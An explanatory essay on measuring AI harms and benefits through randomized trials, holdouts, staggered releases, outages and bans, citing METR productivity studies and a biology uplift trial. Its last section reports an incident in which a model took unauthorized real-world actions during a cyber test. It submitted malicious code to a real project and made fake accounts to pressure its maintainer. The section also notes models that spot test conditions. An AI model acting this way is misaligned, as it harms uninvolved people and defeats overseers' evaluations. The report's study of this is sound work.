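The newest arrangement in the United States is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). This implements an accord that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the December deadline. The focus on internal controls suggests the audits will cover company practice. Neither deadline requires the auditors to publish findings or to measure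 harm outside the companies.

To trace a scam from the AI conversation to the bank transfer, an investigator would need records from both the AI company and the bank, and a way to match them. This could be impossible if the criminal opened the AI account under a false name or the victim never told the bank.

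## Finding a comparison when most people already use AI

Even if investigators could match every scam to the AI conversation behind it, they would need to know how many of those scams would have happened without AI. Evaluators of a bail tool can compare its results with hearings where the judge had no score, but evaluators of frontier AI have fewer comparisons available. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week, and people who still avoid AI probably differ from everyone else in age, work and trust in technology. They are also exposed to AI's effects, because they can receive AI-written scam emails.

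### How METR lost its control group

The best-documented case of a disappearing comparison group comes from the nonprofit METR's experiments on how fast programmers work. These experiments don't measure whether AI is safe, but any safety trial that needs people to go without AI could run into the same problem.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 tasks, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%. People's own estimates are therefore a poor substitute for a comparison group.

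In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer AI tools, which eventually covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later results are inconclusive, since they are consistent with a useful saving and with a slowdown. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) gives a more basic reason to distrust them: more programmers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI.

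Of the programmers who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR (2026) that they held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work by hand. METR thinks the main cause was that programmers now expected more from AI, though higher pay might bring some of them back.

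### How withheld tasks distort the result

Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks that would take equally long without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30, for an average saving of 25%. If the programmer submits all 70 of the first kind and a share h of the second, the average saving among submitted tasks, in percent, is

(70 × 10 + 30h × 60) / (70 + 30h)

| High-saving tasks withheld | Average saving among submitted tasks |
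|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Half | 18.8% |
| All | 10% |

Random assignment still gives an unbiased estimate of the saving on the tasks that enter the experiment. But if programmers withhold every task on which AI would save a lot, the estimate will be 10% when the saving across all their work is 25%, and recruiting more programmers will only make that estimate more precise.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for signs of this bias in METR's published data. The average time saving was about 6%. It was 12% on tasks where the programmer had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and programmers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains, which raised the estimate to 20%. Selection could therefore hide a substantial benefit, but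 the 20% is a deliberately high guess about work that nobody recorded. TFD also chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a large difference, and did not give margins of error.

Some programmers also dropped tasks after they were randomly assigned, which is worse because it undermines the randomization. Suppose each group has 50 tasks that take two hours without AI and 50 that take ten, for an average of six hours. If AI saves 20% of the time, the average with AI is 4.8 hours. But if programmers abandon 20 of the long tasks in the group without AI, the average for the tasks they finish is five hours, and AI appears to save only 4%. One person in METR's experiment finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

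In a safety trial, the bias could go either way. People who refuse to give up a chatbot for a month may be the ones who depend on it most, so a trial without them could underestimate the harm of dependence. A trial that mainly attracted people who already wanted to quit could overestimate it.

### METR's later attempts

METR considered randomizing programmers instead of tasks, so that each person would use AI for everything or for nothing. This would stop people from choosing which tasks to withhold, but even more people might refuse to take part, and the estimate would be less precise. By July 2026, programmers' preference for using AI had ruled out a randomized trial, according to METR researcher Kwa (2026).

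Kwa instead tried to infer AI's effect from the amount of code written at Anthropic, where contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic model implies that each researcher's output rose by a factor of

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

But AI may use more lines of code to do the same job. If it uses 1.83 times as many, a rough estimate from METR's first experiment, the formula gives 2.1 instead. Kwa thinks the true figure is probably above two but notes that others at METR disagree. With a comparison group, researchers could measure output directly without guessing how much the extra code was worth.

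*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR staff then spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic from the inside and estimated that it was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't fully check this reasoning.

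The latest experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone spent eight hours making the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Under this design, participants could not withhold tasks and did not have to work without AI.

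This pilot measures the difference between two models, not the total effect of AI. Fable 5 would make people 3.6 times as fast as people without AI if Opus 4.6 already made them twice as fast on this task, but only 1.8 times as fast if Opus 4.6 made no difference. A safety trial of this kind could likewise show that a new model causes more harm than the last one, but not how much harm either causes compared with using no AI.

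### Staggered release

An AI company could create a comparison group by giving a new model to randomly chosen customers first and to the rest a few months later. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), used a gradual rollout to study 5,172 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by 15%. The company did not randomize the whole rollout, so the estimate depends on accounting for differences between early and late users. The sepsis trial in Saudi Arabia avoided that weakness by randomly choosing when each ward's alerts began.

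In a waiting-list trial of a frontier AI model, people on the list would still have the company's previous model and its competitors' models. The trial would therefore measure the effect of getting one new model early, which is useful to a company deciding whether to continue a release. Such a trial is also fairly easy to justify ethically when the company can't serve everyone at once, although the people who get the model first bear the risk of unknown faults and the others have to wait for any benefits.

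Comparing customers who get early access with those who don't would miss most effects on other people. If early access helps a criminal write better scam emails, the victims may be customers in either group or not customers at all. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (Wilder and Zhou, 2025) recommends randomizing whole groups when researchers can't confine an algorithm to particular individuals. A company could release a model region by region and compare fraud rates, but scammers can target people in other regions, and there would be few regions to compare.

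### Randomized safeguards and holdouts

Researchers can randomly vary one feature of a chatbot without asking anyone to give it up. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, either by text or with one of two voices, and to have different kinds of conversation. People who used it more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but the researchers had not randomized how much anyone used it, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more. Because everyone in the trial had a chatbot, the trial couldn't show whether having one makes people lonelier.

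A company could test a safeguard the same way. Suppose one user in 1,000 goes to hospital for self-harm each year and a new safeguard would reduce that by 5%. By the formula used for the Dane County trial, the company would need about 6.1 million users in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. The largest AI companies have far more users than that, although no court has that many defendants. Linking users to hospital records would be harder, and would require their consent or some other legal basis.

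Withholding a safeguard from millions of people is hard to defend if the company has good reason to believe it works. Testing two versions against each other is easier to justify when experts disagree about which is better. For example, a chatbot could give a helpline number in a distressing conversation and then either end the conversation or keep talking. An independent board could stop the trial early if one group did clearly worse.

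A holdout is a randomly chosen group that stays without a feature after everyone else gets it, so that the two groups can still be compared. Dane County and the Colorado child protection agency lost their holdouts when they gave everyone access to the tool. Internet companies are familiar with long-running comparisons. Wang and Baiocchi describe methods that Hohnhold and colleagues published in 2015 for measuring how people's response to online ads changes with repeated exposure. One method starts different groups at different times.

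An AI holdout would gradually become less useful because users who lacked a feature could find something similar elsewhere. As evidence of a benefit accumulated, the holdout would also become harder to justify. Keeping people on an old model might leave them without later security fixes.

Misuse creates another problem, because blocked users can move into the comparison group. Suppose 1,000 criminals use a chatbot for fraud, and a safeguard that always works covers a random half of accounts. It blocks 500 criminals, but 300 of them open new accounts that don't have the safeguard. The company would find no criminals using the protected accounts for fraud and 800 using the others. The safeguard would appear to stop all fraud, but the number of criminals using the chatbot would have fallen by only 20%. The company also could not learn from the trial what those 800 would do if it protected every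 account.

### Encouraging people to use AI or go without it

Researchers could instead offer a random group a free subscription or training, and let everyone decide for themselves whether to use AI. If the offer affects people only by changing whether they use AI, and doesn't put anyone off, then

effect of using AI = difference in outcomes / difference in use

This is the effect on people whose use depends on the offer. It leaves out those who would use AI anyway and those who never would.

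The method needs enormous samples once most people use AI. Suppose AI use raises someone's yearly risk of losing money to a scam from 1% to 1.2%, and 80% of people already use AI. If the offer raises this to 85%, the encouraged group's risk is higher by only

0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 percentage points

A trial that could assign people to use AI or go without would need about 43,000 people in each group to detect the effect. The encouragement trial would need about 18 million. Researchers would also find it hard to justify encouraging something they suspect is harmful, unless the offer also had a clear benefit.

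Paying regular users to stop can change behaviour much more. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, and found that deactivation made them slightly happier and less well informed about the news. But someone who quits alone still has friends on Facebook, so the study does not show what would happen if everyone quit.

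Arranging for people to go without AI could be expensive. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median participant said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, or about $2,300 for someone earning $8,000 that month. METR considers this weak evidence because the question was hypothetical and the answers varied widely. It suggests taking away people's access with some probability so that the choice has real consequences. Smaller studies can describe what going without AI is like. *Researchers Studied What Happens When You Take ChatGPT Away* reports on a four-day diary study of ten office workers whose routines were disrupted, but a study that small and short can't usefully estimate a rare harm.

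### Outages and national bans

When an AI service breaks down, all its users lose access at once, without anyone having to volunteer to give it up. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* treats a worldwide ChatGPT outage in December 2024 as a natural experiment and examines how people responded on Reddit, describing both emotional attachment and practical reliance. But people who post about an outage are probably more upset than most users, and the study does not measure how much harm the outage caused or prevented.

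Even with good outcome data, an outage shows the effect of suddenly losing AI, which is different from the effect of never having had it. In the invented trial of doctors described earlier, the tool's real benefit was four percentage points, but doctors who had just lost it did eight points worse than those who still had it. A study of an outage would find only the eight-point gap and make the tool look twice as useful as it was.

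Outages also tend to last hours, while a scam may take weeks. Users can switch to another service, although sometimes the other service is failing too. Anthropic reported errors across all its Claude models on the same day that ChatGPT went down in February 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Suffers Major Outage, Indian Users Largely Unaffected* (2026).

A national ban lasts longer and could also reveal effects on non-users. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023 after the country's data protection regulator intervened. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. The ban also increased the use of tools that bypass internet restrictions,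 so it partly tested how quickly people could regain access.

Researchers can study Italy's ban on ChatGPT without having to justify imposing it. But the ban covered only one country, and anything else that changed there in the same month could affect the result. Fraud would be especially difficult to study, since criminals abroad could still use AI to target Italians.

### When the tested model is out of date

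A well-designed trial can still take too long. In summer 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to practise basic techniques, including steps towards building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use AI, and the rest had only the internet. Few randomized comparisons address a serious safety risk this directly.

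AI did not significantly increase the share of people who completed all three core tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* estimates that people with AI were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task in the virus-building sequence, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The paper concludes that AI did not substantially increase novices' success, but the interval includes a more than twofold increase as well as a 26% reduction. The evidence that AI helped people get through intermediate steps was better.

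Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, writes in a METR (2026) essay that AI companies launched four new frontier models while it was under way. At that pace, they would have released another dozen or so by the time the results came out in February 2026. The trial had cost $1.9 million and taken four people more than a year.

Keeping everyone on one version of a model would not solve this, because the results might apply to a product few people still use. If participants always used the newest version, the results would be an average over several versions, as in Allegheny County.

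Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months to check the quicker tests companies run before each release. Adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap once researchers have recruited participants. The proposal makes sense only if a company can act on a bad result. A company can strengthen the safeguards on a model on its own servers, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

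Even a trial of a model that is still in use may underestimate what people will be able to do with it a year later, after they have learned to use it better and other companies have built tools around it. In Active Site's trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although pictures of a failed experiment might have helped the AI find the problem.

### Rerunning the model

Researchers can put an AI model back in almost the same situation, change one fact and see whether it acts differently. They can't do this with judges or nurses, because a real event such as a bail hearing happens only once.

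The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, did this after an incident in July 2026. It had asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to break into a simulated computer network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards against hacking off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

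During the test, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this explained the attack by restarting the task just before the model submitted the code. The model was working from a summary of its earlier steps, and the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Another program simulated the internet's responses, so the reruns could not affect anyone.

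Mythos 5 continued the attack in every rerun the researchers observed with all 16 additions, although when asked directly it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced attacks to three in 25 (12%, with an interval from about 3% to 31%). These results are good evidence that the model's mistaken statements about the maintainer were not the only reason for the attack, and that an explicit instruction greatly reduced attacks but did not reliably prevent them.

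Reruns are less informative when a model detects that it is in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from this part of the study for that reason. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 did not attack, but the researchers think this may be partly because it more often identified the situation as a possible test. The reruns also started from a single incident with safeguards off, so they can't show how often the publicly available models would do something similar.

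The larger limitation is that researchers can rerun the model but can't observe how people would have responded to its new output. If they replayed a scammer's conversation with a new safeguard in place, they could learn whether the model would have refused to write the email, but not whether the scammer would then have given up, switched to another model or written it without help, or whether the victim would have believed the new email.
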